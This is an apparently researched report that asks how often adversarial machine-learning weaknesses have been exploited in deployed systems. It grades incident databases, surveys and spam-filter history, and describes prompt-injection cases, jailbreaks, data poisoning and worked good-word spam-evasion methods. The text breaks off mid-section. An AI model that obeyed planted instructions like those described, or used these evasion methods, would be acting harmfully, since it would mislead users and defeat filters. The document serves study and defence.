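# How often adversarial weaknesses found in the lab have been exploited in deployed systems

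## What counts as real exploitation

Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. A developer collects data, such as emails that people have marked as spam or wanted. A training procedure then adjusts a large mathematical function, called the model, until its outputs fit the data. The trained model can then produce outputs for new inputs. Spam filters, face recognition, driver-assistance cameras and chatbots all work this way.

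Adversarial machine learning studies the mistakes that people deliberately cause models to make, rather than accidental ones. Its roots go back to the 1980s, and by 2004 researchers were showing how to get messages past simple spam filters. The field grew fast after 2013, when two groups independently published methods for computing small changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, reports more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

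Most of those papers are about what an attacker could do. How often anyone has done it to a deployed system for their own purposes is a separate question, and the answer varies widely depending on what counts as exploitation.

### Four ways to make a model err

An adversarial weakness is a flaw that lets an attacker make a machine-learning system err by choosing its input or training data. Four kinds come up often.

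Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. For example, a spammer might write "fr3e m0ney" because the recipient can still read the offer, but a filter trained to flag the correct spelling may let it through.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants data that makes the model err in the way they want. If a shopkeeper's friends all mark a rival's newsletter as spam, a filter that learns from such reports will start to block the newsletter for everyone.

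A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block. For example, a user asks a chatbot how to open a neighbour's lock, gets a refusal, and then asks for a scene in a novel in which a burglar explains how to do it to an apprentice.

Prompt injection is text that a language model receives as data but follows as an instruction. For example, a traveller might ask an assistant to summarise a hotel's reviews, one of which contains a line telling AI systems to recommend this hotel over all others. This is indirect prompt injection because the line comes from a third party's page. The traveller is the victim, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. Prompt injection can do more harm when the assistant is an AI agent, a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account, because a planted line can then lead to a purchase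 or a forwarded message as well as a bad summary.

### The laboratory definition, and why attackers ignore it

Much of the research rests on a narrower and more exact notion, the adversarial example. In the notation that Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, take from the literature, the attacker wins when two conditions hold together:

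‖A(x) − x‖ₚ ≤ ε  and  f(A(x)) ≠ y

Here x is the original input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of a photograph's pixels. A is the attacker's procedure, so A(x) is the altered photograph. The model is f and the right answer is y, so the second condition means that the model gets the altered photograph wrong. The first condition limits the distance between the two versions, written with double bars, to ε (epsilon). The small p sets how that distance is measured. With p = 0 it is the number of values changed, with p = 2 it is the ordinary straight-line distance, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single value. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.03 with p = ∞ lets the attacker change every pixel by up to three per cent of the full range, which a person will usually miss.

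A white-box attacker, who knows the model's internals, can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the model's error the most. The attacker shifts all the pixels slightly in those directions, trims the total change to fit the budget, and often repeats the step many times. A black-box attacker, who sees only the model's outputs, can estimate useful directions by sending many slightly different queries, or can train a substitute model, attack it, and hope the same attack works on the target.

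The budget, which limits how much an attacker may change an image, is useful in the laboratory. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after a tiny change, so the original label y stays correct and nobody has to relabel thousands of altered images by hand. Researchers can then score any defence by the share of test images the model still classifies correctly under attack, and compare it with other defences.

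Attackers outside the laboratory don't have to keep their changes to an input within a set limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) looked for a real product or service where an attack would have to be invisible to a person, and found no compelling example. The paper ranks attackers by how much freedom they have. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers are on the pirate's side. A spammer who composes an image from scratch only has to deliver a message, and there is no original image to compare it with. A thief holding a stolen phone can show its camera anything. A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over without knowing anything about machine learning.

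Lp distance is also a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, yet for most images it produces a large distance, whatever the value of p. A limit on Lp distance therefore excludes some changes that an attacker could make without anyone noticing.

Gilmer and colleagues tested how well a defence built for the ε rule works when attackers ignore the rule. They took the strongest defence then available for a standard collection of handwritten digits, a model trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 on every pixel. When the attack changed background pixels freely but left the digit legible, the model misclassified every image. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the model, after a median of six queries, and the attacker didn't need to know anything about the model.

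Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, who had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, came to a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020). They concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make such finely measured changes, because they rarely control the exact numbers that reach the model, and that no defender can restrict attackers to such changes. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, still defends small-change research as basic science that may become relevant to security later. That defence of the research is fair, but it gives no reason to use ε when counting attacks.

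### Five levels of evidence

Ordinary computer security has already settled a similar question. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have used. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains that a flaw is listed only if there is reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission, intending to succeed. Failed attempts count, including attacks on honeypots (decoy machines that defenders set up to attract intruders), but scanning, security research and proof-of-concept code do not.

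According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, attackers have used less than 4% of known software vulnerabilities. A low rate of exploitation is therefore normal, and finding one in machine learning would not by itself show that research on adversarial weaknesses was misguided.

Machine learning needs a finer scale than a catalogue with one entry rule, because fooling a model often falls short of getting what the attacker wanted. A driver who doctors a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it may only guarantee that a human looks at the photograph, as Gilmer and colleagues point out. Five levels keep these things apart:

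1. Laboratory result: researchers fool a research model, often one they trained themselves on a public dataset.
2. Product demonstration: researchers fool a product or service that other people use.
3. Attempt: someone with a purpose of their own tries the trick on a system in use, whether or not it works.
4. Confirmed success: reliable evidence shows that the system erred because of the trick and that the attacker got what they wanted from the error.
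5. Measured harm: someone has put a figure on the damage, in money, stolen records or injured people.

Exploitation in the wild begins with an attempted attack. It differs from research in who carries out the attack and why, though the technique may be identical to one in a published paper. Much of the literature falls well short of this threshold. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021 and found that only a fifth experimented on real machine-learning systems.

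The levels rank incidents by evidence, not seriousness. A campaign of a million blocked attempts may deserve more attention than one fraud with a known loss of $200. Many successful attacks will never be graded above "attempt" because the victim didn't investigate or didn't tell anyone. The last two levels can differ greatly for jailbreaks, because a user who extracts forbidden instructions has succeeded, but the harm depends on what that user does next.

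Even careful writers blur the distinction between research demonstrations and real attacks. The introduction to the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) lists, as "well-known cases", cars swerving into oncoming lanes, stop signs misread as speed limits and people in glasses misidentified in high-security settings. Researchers staged all of these. The taxonomy later separates fraudsters' attempts from researchers' demonstrations, but someone who read only the introduction would count several demonstrations as successful real-world attacks. Raff and colleagues apply a similar test, based on setting and malice.

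Purpose is the hardest part of the rule to apply. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on an expert workshop, gives the example of sunglasses, which make a face harder to recognise. Some people wear them for that reason, and others wear them because it is sunny. Without evidence of intent, such as a ban the wearer was trying to evade, the case should not count even as an attempt.

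### Computed or guessed, and who came first

It is also worth recording for every case whether the attacker found the input by computation or by human guesswork, because this affects which defence would have helped. For example, training a model to resist tiny computed changes does little against someone who crops a logo.

The evidence seldom shows how an attacker made an adversarial input. Apruzzese and colleagues studied 100 phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector and found blurred logos, stretched logos and missing company names. They thought it unlikely that the attackers had computed gradients, but conceded that only the attackers could say for certain. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker who has a program try random changes and keep the best one, without using gradients. It makes sense to count this as computation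 too, because a program does the searching, and to record gradient use separately where there is evidence of it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients against network intrusion detection systems.

It also matters whether researchers or attackers found the weakness first. Spammers were evading filters for years before deep learning existed, so papers on filter evasion partly describe what attackers were already doing. When researchers find a weakness first, publishing it may warn defenders, but it may also help attackers. CISA reports that, of the ordinary software flaws that attackers exploit, 42% are exploited on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. If a published weakness in a widely used machine-learning product goes years without a known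 attempt to exploit it, either attackers have little use for it or nobody is able to detect them using it.

### Three invented cases

A university group computes a pattern, prints it on a T-shirt and tests it on the people-counting camera in a shop, with the owner's consent. The camera misses the wearer on 17 of 20 walks. This counts as a product demonstration with a computed input, carried out first by researchers. Press coverage would not raise its level, even if a newspaper reported that such shirts make shoppers invisible.

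A hypothetical seller of counterfeit handbags notices that an online marketplace keeps deleting her photographs. She starts draping a scarf over half of each logo, and the deletions stop. The marketplace later traces 300 listings and £40,000 of sales to her, and finds that its image model had approved every listing. This is exploitation with measured harm, although she found the method by guesswork rather than from a research paper. The scarf would also change the images by more than any limit (ε) a laboratory might set on alterations.

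The third case is harder to classify. A job applicant adds a line in white type on a white page, telling any AI system to rank his CV first. The employer uses a language model to sort applications, and he gets an interview. He had a purpose of his own and the system was live, so this is at least an attempt at prompt injection. But he may have got the interview because he was a good candidate. To find out, the employer would have to run the same CV again without the hidden line. Suppose the CV then ranks fourth instead of first, and the top ten applicants all get interviews. He would have got an interview anyway, so under the rule the case remains an attempt, with a note that the hidden line changed the model's ranking. If he was a security consultant who wanted material for a talk on screening software, the case would instead count as a product demonstration.

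### Narrow and broad readings of "adversarial"

Much of the disagreement about how often these weaknesses have been exploited in deployed systems comes from how people define "adversarial." In the narrow sense, an adversarial input is a computed perturbation of the kind the ε definition describes, while in the broad sense it is any input that someone chose in order to fool a model. Gilmer and colleagues use the broad sense and point out that much of the later literature drifted toward the narrow one.

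The number of real exploits depends heavily on the definition, as the 100 phishing pages show. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the pages had little in common with gradient-based adversarial examples, while Vassilev and colleagues write that the same study identified "100 adversarial examples". The same screenshots can therefore count as about zero cases or as a hundred without either count being a factual error. Opinion is also divided on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to produce racist messages in 2016. Raff and colleagues mention Tay as a poisoning attack in their introduction but leave it out of their case studies because people carried out the attack by hand.

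A narrow definition of real exploitation excludes misspelt spam, hand-written jailbreaks and prompt injections in plain English. Very few cases remain, and it is easy to conclude that researchers have spent years studying a threat that never materialised. But exploitation looks routine if the definition is broad enough to include decades of daily attacks on spam filters.

Both readings have drawbacks. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the word "adversarial" confuses security practitioners, for whom "everything is adversarial", and a broad reading that covers everything is no help in counting. The narrow reading depends on whether the attacker computed the input, which investigators can rarely establish, and it leaves out cases whose victims lost just as much money. The broad reading works better for counting exploitation, provided that the purpose test excludes the sunglasses and each entry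 records whether the input was computed or guessed. Anyone who prefers the narrow count can then extract it from the broad one. The narrow count is still the right one for judging defences that guard only against small computed changes.

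## Collecting the cases and allowing for the missing ones

Nobody keeps a register of exploited machine-learning weaknesses with an entry rule as strict as CISA's. Anyone who wants a count has to piece it together from incident databases, surveys of firms, companies' monitoring data and criminal cases. These sources exist for other purposes, and each misses some cases and includes others that don't belong.

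### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a large public collection that accepts any alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. In March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), a review of the data that security teams could use to track attacks on AI. Typical entries include a driverless car that killed a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest after a face-recognition match, neither of which involved an attempt to fool a model. Contributors can label an entry with the attacker's intent, but the label is optional and most reports lack it, so finding out how many of the 1,366 incidents were attacks requires reading them.

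ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, is closer to the subject. It comes from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and included 33 case studies in September 2025. That month, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) announced a label for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means the technique worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker used it in an incident. The first two match the laboratory result and the product demonstration on the five-level scale, but "Realized" doesn't distinguish between attempts, successes and measured harm. It also covers steps that don't involve fooling a model, such as downloading publicly available models and datasets.

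The catalogue has grown quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 20 new case studies from a project with 16 companies, along with easier submission and monthly releases. This growth is good for defenders, but the number of entries partly reflects how much effort people put into collecting them.

Each case study has a label of its own, "Incident" or "Exercise". In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the 13 consecutive entries numbered 42 to 54, which date from December 2025 to March 2026, comprise eight exercises and five incidents. None of the five incidents shows an attacker successfully fooling a model:

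- Spies used an OpenAI service as a covert channel for sending commands to malware on a victim's computer.
- Malware that Ukrainian authorities linked to a Russian state-backed group asked a language model to write its commands. The model was the attacker's tool, not the target.
- Someone published a fake email connector for AI agents, waited until it was popular, and then added code that copied every email to them. The theft worked, but through ordinary malicious code.
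- An intruder slipped code into Amazon's coding assistant that told an AI agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon released it unknowingly, and a syntax error stopped it from running.
- A malware prototype contained text telling AI analysis tools to report that they had found nothing. It failed on the models that the security firm Check Point tested.

The last two are attempts at most. Thirteen entries are too few to estimate a proportion for the whole catalogue, but they show that something called an "incident" may not involve a fooled model.

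Some exercises also take place outside the laboratory. In one, a researcher put a booby-trapped add-on for a personal AI assistant into a public registry, and 16 strangers downloaded and ran it within eight hours. A thief could have reached the same people, but the researcher only showed them a warning, so this counts as a product demonstration.

Other writers tend to drop these distinctions when they cite the catalogue. CTID (2024), the MITRE centre that develops ATLAS with member companies, described a batch of case studies as coming from real attacks "or realistic red teaming exercises", in which testers play the attacker. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary page, calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals". Krawczyk and colleagues repeat counts of 500 adversarial attacks from a dataset named after ATLAS and 89 "real-world" attack scenarios from ATLAS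 and the AI Incident Database. The 500 cannot all be ATLAS case studies, because ATLAS had only 33 in September 2025.

### Surveys of firms

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) also went to firms directly. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, they combined earlier reports with incidents they collected themselves, for a total of 32 AI security incidents. Many of these stemmed from neglect of ordinary good practice in security and privacy, so not all 32 involved a fooled model. They also wanted to study the attackers' motives, but couldn't do so thoroughly because published accounts leave out crucial information about the company and its AI application. This gap complicates any count that depends on the attacker's purpose.

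Siva Kumar and colleagues (2020) sampled 28 companies in 11 industries and found that only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models, as Raff and colleagues note. The study predates ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest. Low investment is also weak evidence about attacks, since a firm may spend nothing because nobody attacks it or because it hasn't noticed the attacks.

The most detailed survey asked about opportunity. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, questioned 271 people who worked with AI in industry between April and July 2023. They compared what outsiders could reach in practice with what attack papers assume:

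| What an attack needs | Share of the 271 respondents |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can query the model and also have its internals (white-box evasion) | 4.1% |
| Outsiders can query the model but lack its internals (black-box evasion) | 34.6% |
| Outsiders can reach the final training data directly | 6.6% |
| The firm fine-tunes a model that someone else built | 48.1% |

An attack's success also depends on how many queries the system allows. The attacks in eight of the 11 black-box papers compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100, too few for the attacks in those eight papers, and about as many set no limit.

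The figure for training data probably understates the exposure. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, where an outsider could plant malicious data before the firm collected it.

These figures count vulnerable set-ups, not attacks. The authors call the share of vulnerable set-ups "rather small" and suggest that this may help explain why so few incidents have come to light. They also asked respondents how easily they would detect an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100, but dropped the question because the answers were spread around 50 and uninformative. If practitioners can't say whether they would notice an attack, their reports of having suffered none are weak evidence that none occurred.

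The sample is also limited because respondents came through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online AI communities, and about three-quarters of their companies had headquarters in Europe or North America. The survey excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about jailbreaks or prompt injection.

### Telemetry and court records

Companies that run filters, platforms and chatbots see far more attacks than any public database contains. Their monitoring data, known as telemetry, is the best source on attempted attacks. But a company can count only the attacks it recognises, and it uses its own definition of an attack. If blocked attempts double in a year, there may be twice as many attackers, or the detector may have improved. Outsiders can seldom tell which, because companies usually publish totals without the inputs.

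Court and police records cover very few cases, since somebody must first have traced a suspect, but investigators often quantify the loss and establish what the offender wanted. These cases are hard to find because the charge is likely to be fraud or theft. A search for "adversarial machine learning" would miss a conviction for insurance fraud in which the defendant had doctored photographs to get past an image model.

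### Eight cases and six tests

Raff and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to separate real cases from staged ones. They began with the ATLAS case studies and removed any that lacked a detailed account elsewhere or in which people had done all the work by hand. They then added well-known papers that presented their attacks as practical or "real-world", for a total of eight cases.

They checked each case for six problems:

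1. The attacker could reach the same goal by an easier route.
2. The attack would not get a realistic attacker what they wanted.
3. The defender could largely stop it with measures outside machine learning.
4. It took place in a purely academic setting, with curated data.
5. Academics carried it out under realistic conditions or on a real product, but without malice.
6. Someone reported it to the maker, who fixed it, and nobody has confirmed malicious use.

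The last column below grades each case on the five-level scale.

| Case | Problems that Raff and colleagues found | Level of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless-looking text added to malware to get past Cylance's antivirus product | Reported to the maker | Product demonstration |
| Copying a translation model by querying it | Academic setting; no malice; little to gain | Product demonstration, though of copying rather than error |
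| A face-recognition firm's code and data left open online | Reported to the maker | None: a leak that could have helped an attacker |
| A printed sticker on a hat to defeat face recognition | Academic setting; little to gain; easier routes | Laboratory result |
| Emails that got past Proofpoint's spam filter | Little to gain; reported to the maker | Product demonstration |
| Tax fraud in China using stolen photos and deepfakes | Other defences would have helped | Measured harm: $77 million |
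| Google's evidence that Bing was copying its search results | None | None: Google was gathering evidence against a rival |
| A sound that makes a voice check accept the wrong speaker | Academic setting; other defences would have helped; little to gain | Laboratory result |

Only the Chinese tax fraud shows a malicious outsider fooling a model and causing a loss.

Not all six tests help determine whether an attack happened. The tax fraud is marked down because fingerprints or in-person registration would have made it harder. That is useful advice for a tax office, but the $77 million fraud still happened. The Bing episode passes all six tests, yet Raff and colleagues say that neither side needed machine learning for it. The tests about academic settings, malice and disclosure are useful for counting cases. The others help predict whether anyone will bother to attack, or help choose a defence.

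One case in eight isn't an exploitation rate either, because the authors picked the eight. They added famous papers, which ensured that several cases would be academic, and left out attacks done by hand, the kind that needs the least skill. The review does show that a deliberate search for well-documented cases found only one with a criminal and a loss. Other searches had similar results. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for incidents involving gradients and found none. Raff and colleagues also note that a 2021 survey of attacks on recommender systems documented none in the wild, and that a 2022 survey of data poisoning marked no real-life examples.

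The review first appeared in 2023 and was published at a conference in 2025. Both versions have the same eight cases, tests and verdicts. The newer abstract argues a position instead of announcing a survey. The newer version also credits Apruzzese and colleagues, no longer claims to be first, and adds that its risk ratings apply to the average company, not to every attacker or use. Since the cases haven't changed, the review shouldn't be treated as evidence about AI agents despite its 2025 date, because agents barely appeared in the record when the cases were chosen.

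### Overcounting and undercounting

Some of the overcounting has a commercial motive. Adversa AI (2025), a company that sells security testing for AI systems, advertised a report with "17 real-world case studies" and the line "Don't wait to be next". The cases may all be genuine, but a firm that profits from customers' worry has little reason to leave out doubtful ones. Academics have a weaker incentive to overcount, because a paper on an attack looks more important if such attacks are already happening.

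Some incidents go uncounted because victims have reasons not to report them. A bank that admits someone fooled its identity check may lose customers and attract imitators. MITRE runs a scheme for sharing anonymised incidents, which should make it easier to come forward, but anonymity can also remove the details about company and system that Grosse and colleagues found missing. *Position* (2024), a paper on how the disclosure of security flaws applies to AI, points out that the EU's AI Act asks for incident reports that describe harm and impact, not the security side of what happened. A firm could therefore comply fully without telling anyone that the cause was an attack.

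Cases are hardest to count when the victim never finds out. A break-in through ordinary software often leaves evidence, such as a crashed program or an unfamiliar file. A fooled model just gives a wrong answer that looks like its other answers. For example, if a customer doctors a photograph of an intact vase and a parcel insurer's image model approves the damage claim, the insurer's records will show an ordinary claim for a broken vase.

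Overcounting and undercounting don't cancel out, because they affect different kinds of attack. Overcounting mostly comes from treating demonstrations as incidents, and it is worst for attacks that make good stories. Undercounting mostly misses successful attacks that nobody noticed, especially evasion. A hidden instruction on a public web page is easier to study, since anyone can read the page. If there are many more recorded prompt injections than evasions, the difference may therefore reflect what investigators can see.

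A firm can learn something about attacks that have succeeded unnoticed against its own model by checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand. Raff and colleagues recommend this to every firm, whether or not it fears an attack, because the result gives an upper bound on how common attacks can be.

### Choosing a denominator

A number of incidents means little until it is divided by something, and the choice of denominator can change the answer by a factor of hundreds. Suppose researchers have written 200 papers on damage-photo checkers like the parcel insurer's, describing 20 distinct weaknesses. Fifty insurers use such checkers and together receive two million photographs a year. Fraudsters use one of the weaknesses, which appears in a single paper, against five of the insurers, in 400 photographs. All of these rates are then correct:

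| Denominator | Exploitation rate | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.5% | Someone who funds research |
| Disclosed weaknesses | 5% | Someone deciding which flaws to fix |
| Systems in use | 10% | An insurer wondering whether it will be next |
| Inputs | 0.02% | An engineer weighing the cost of a defence |

The number of incidents per paper has no clear meaning, because many papers study the same weakness and many of the 32 incidents that Grosse and colleagues collected came from ordinary security lapses. Dividing those 32 incidents by the 11,000 papers in the NIST taxonomy gives about three incidents per thousand papers.

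Disclosed weaknesses are a better basis, because they allow a comparison with CISA's figure for ordinary software, where less than 4% of known vulnerabilities have been exploited. That figure dates from 2021 and depends on someone noticing the attack, so the true share may be higher. But machine learning has no comparable list of flaws. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities in AVID, an open database of AI flaws whose categories also include bias and poor performance. Even if all 40 were adversarial weaknesses, an exploitation rate of 4% would produce fewer than two exploited cases on average, with about a one-in-five chance of none. The list is therefore too short to show whether attackers exploit weaknesses in machine learning less often than those in other software.

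### What zero cases can show

When a search finds no attacks, the rate may still be above zero. Suppose an auditor checks n inputs, the true share of attacks is p, and the auditor recognises every attack. If the inputs are independent of one another, the chance of finding no attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

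The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean inputs, the auditor can say attacks probably make up no more than 1% of all inputs. After 30,000, the bound is one in 10,000. The approximation is a little too high for small samples, giving 30% for ten inputs when the exact answer is 26%.

By the same rule, to show that attackers exploit less than 4% of weaknesses, an investigator would have to properly monitor more than 75 independent ones and find that none had been exploited.

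Poor detection raises the upper limit. If the auditor recognises only one attack in ten, the limit becomes 30/n, so finding no attacks in 300 inputs rules out only rates above 10%.

The assumption of independence causes more trouble, because attackers learn and copy each other. Suppose the parcel insurer audits 30,000 photographs in January and finds no fraud. In February a customer discovers that the model classifies a parcel as crushed if it is photographed through a wet plastic bag, and posts the trick on a forum. By March hundreds of people are using it. The bound from the January audit was correct for that month, but it didn't hold afterwards because fraudulent claims don't arrive at a fixed rate.

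Systems aren't independent of each other either. Almost half of the respondents to the survey by Grosse and colleagues fine-tuned models that came from elsewhere. If 300 firms build on the same three models, one attack may work against a hundred of them, so 300 firms without an incident provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials.

Attackers also choose their targets. Even if 75 weaknesses that would earn a criminal nothing go unused for years, the next one may be exploited if it gives access to bank accounts. The 3/n bound works best for a particular system over a short period, with fresh samples every month. The parcel insurer should also check its largest payouts separately, since fraudsters would most want to fake those claims and a random sample would contain few of them.

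## Spam, phishing and malware filters

Spammers began fooling learned filters soon after the first ones were deployed, more than twenty years ago. So many messages show signs of this that nobody logs them as separate incidents. People who write malware or build phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to collect passwords, use similar tricks. The hard questions are how often these tricks succeed and whether attackers compute them or guess.

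### Cancelling a suspicious word with honest ones

The classic target is the naive Bayes filter, which researchers first applied to spam in 1998. It learns from sorted mail how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate messages, and scores a new message by adding up the evidence. With natural logarithms, the score that Lowd and Meek (2005) give in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* is:

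score = ln [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ ln [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legit)]

The first term compares how common spam and legitimate mail are overall. Each term in the sum (Σ) compares how likely one of the message's words is to appear in spam versus legitimate mail. The filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the first term is ln 1 = 0, and the threshold is also 0. A message contains the word "refinance", which is 200 times more likely to appear in spam than in legitimate mail. It scores ln 200 = 5.30, which corresponds to a 99.5% probability of spam. The spammer then adds "agenda", "attached", "draft", "minutes" and "Thursday", each three times more likely to appear in legitimate mail than in spam. Each word subtracts ln 3 = 1.10, and together they subtract 5.49, which lowers the score to −0.19 and the probability to 45%. The score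 is now below the threshold, so the filter passes the message with its offer unchanged.

This good-word attack works because the filter is "naive", meaning it treats every word as separate evidence, so the five words count in full even if they appear in no particular order below the advertisement.

A filter is easier to evade if it is cautious about blocking mail. If a provider blocks only messages that are at least 90% likely to be spam, the threshold rises to ln 9 = 2.20, and three good words are enough to get a spam message through. Lowd and Meek saw the same effect when they briefly tuned their filters to block 5% of legitimate mail instead of 10%.

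### Spammers did it first

Spammers were evading deployed filters before researchers studied the attacks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) starts from the observation that naive Bayes filters did well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Developers adapted their filters, and spammers found new tricks. In December 2002, Paul Graham, an early advocate of these filters, was already responding to worries about added words.

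It is less clear how well the early attacks worked. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that opinions followed commercial interest. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that added words got spam through Bayesian filters, while Process Software and Paul Graham, who had Bayesian filters, said they did not. Graham argued that a spammer cannot know which words are most innocent for each person, since they include friends' names and terms from work.

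Adding random words to spam did little to get it past filters. In a test that Graham-Cumming presented in 2004, only 0.04% of spam padded this way got through. Lowd and Meek found that random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. Much of the random text in the spam people received at the time therefore counts as attempted evasion, with no evidence that it helped.

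Better-chosen words did get spam through. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but sets them differently. Each filter served all users, so neither had the protection that Graham attributed to personal vocabulary. The table shows how many added words were needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

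| How the spammer picks words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent words in ordinary English texts | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words frequent in those texts but rare in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found by sending test emails | 59 (3,083 tests) | 20 (4,262 tests) |
| Best good words found by sending test emails | 29 (61,982 tests) | 9 (68,987 tests) |

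The last two methods require a mailbox behind the filter. The attacker takes a legitimate message and changes it into spam one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The attacker then adds dictionary words to this barely blocked message, one per test, and keeps any word that gets it delivered again. Lowd and Meek thought that sending 100,000 test emails would be reasonable to get 10 million messages past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

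This search is a laboratory result, a computed black-box attack that needs no gradients. Lowd and Meek thought spammers' own good-word attacks might be less sophisticated, and they gave no example of a spammer running such a search.

In Dalvi and colleagues' general model, the spammer looks for the changes that bring a message under the threshold with the least loss, and makes them only if that loss is smaller than the value of delivery. If each added word loses the spammer one unit, because the advertisement reads worse, and a delivered message earns four, the five-word disguise isn't worth using. Their filter predicts the spammer's best move and adjusts its scores in advance. In their experiments it could greatly outperform an ordinary filter, but each side had to know what the other stood to lose, and the spammer had to know how the filter worked. Lowd and Meek called such assumptions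 unrealistic.

Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, frequent retraining. Before retraining, the best word lists made the naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter over 99% less. After the researchers added examples of the attack to the training data, both filters blocked about as much as they had originally. But the researchers tested the retrained filters on the same kind of attack they had added to the training data. A spammer could start again with a new list, and Lowd and Meek could only assume, "and hope!", that defenders would be faster.

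Later filters have the same weakness. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reports tests in which adding or substituting words sharply reduced filters' accuracy, while splitting or disguising words had limited effect. One spammer used a more inventive version against Gmail. The spammer noticed that Gmail displayed only the last copy when the same attachment appeared several times in an email, and put the names of many reputable websites in the hidden first copy. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, describes the case in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018).

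### Poisoning a filter through its training data

Retraining gives attackers a second way in, because the filter learns from mail that spammers send and from reports that they can file.

Graham-Cumming tested the first possibility on a filter that retrained on every message, using its own classifications as labels. He sent it spam consisting of one invented eight-letter word, such as HLAHEJGE, under a real spam header. Each new word slightly reduced every genuine spam word's share of the spam vocabulary, making those words weaker evidence of spam. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam emails delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable".

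A few months later, Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) described a weakness in POPFile, a free filter that counted every repetition of a word within a message. Other filters counted only the number of messages containing the word. Both papers are demonstrations by people who wanted better filters.

False reports are the better-documented route. According to Bursztein, some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is data poisoning in the wild, because the spammers deliberately targeted a deployed filter. Bursztein does not say that any of the four changed the filter's behavior, so they count only as attempts.

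His advice on defence suggests why such campaigns can fail. A provider can limit how much of the training data comes from any small group of users or internet addresses. It can also run the new filter beside the old one on the same traffic to look for unexpected changes, and refuse to launch a filter that misclassifies messages from a fixed, known collection. A spammer with thousands of accounts may get around the first measure but still be caught by the others.

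### 9,000 doubtful phishing pages

In most of this evidence, attackers guessed or searched by trial and error. After a research seminar in July 2022, where several people from industry said that attackers guess, Apruzzese and colleagues tried to find out whether real attackers also use gradients. They found no such case in the AI Incident Database, so they asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, a deep-learning system in use by customers.

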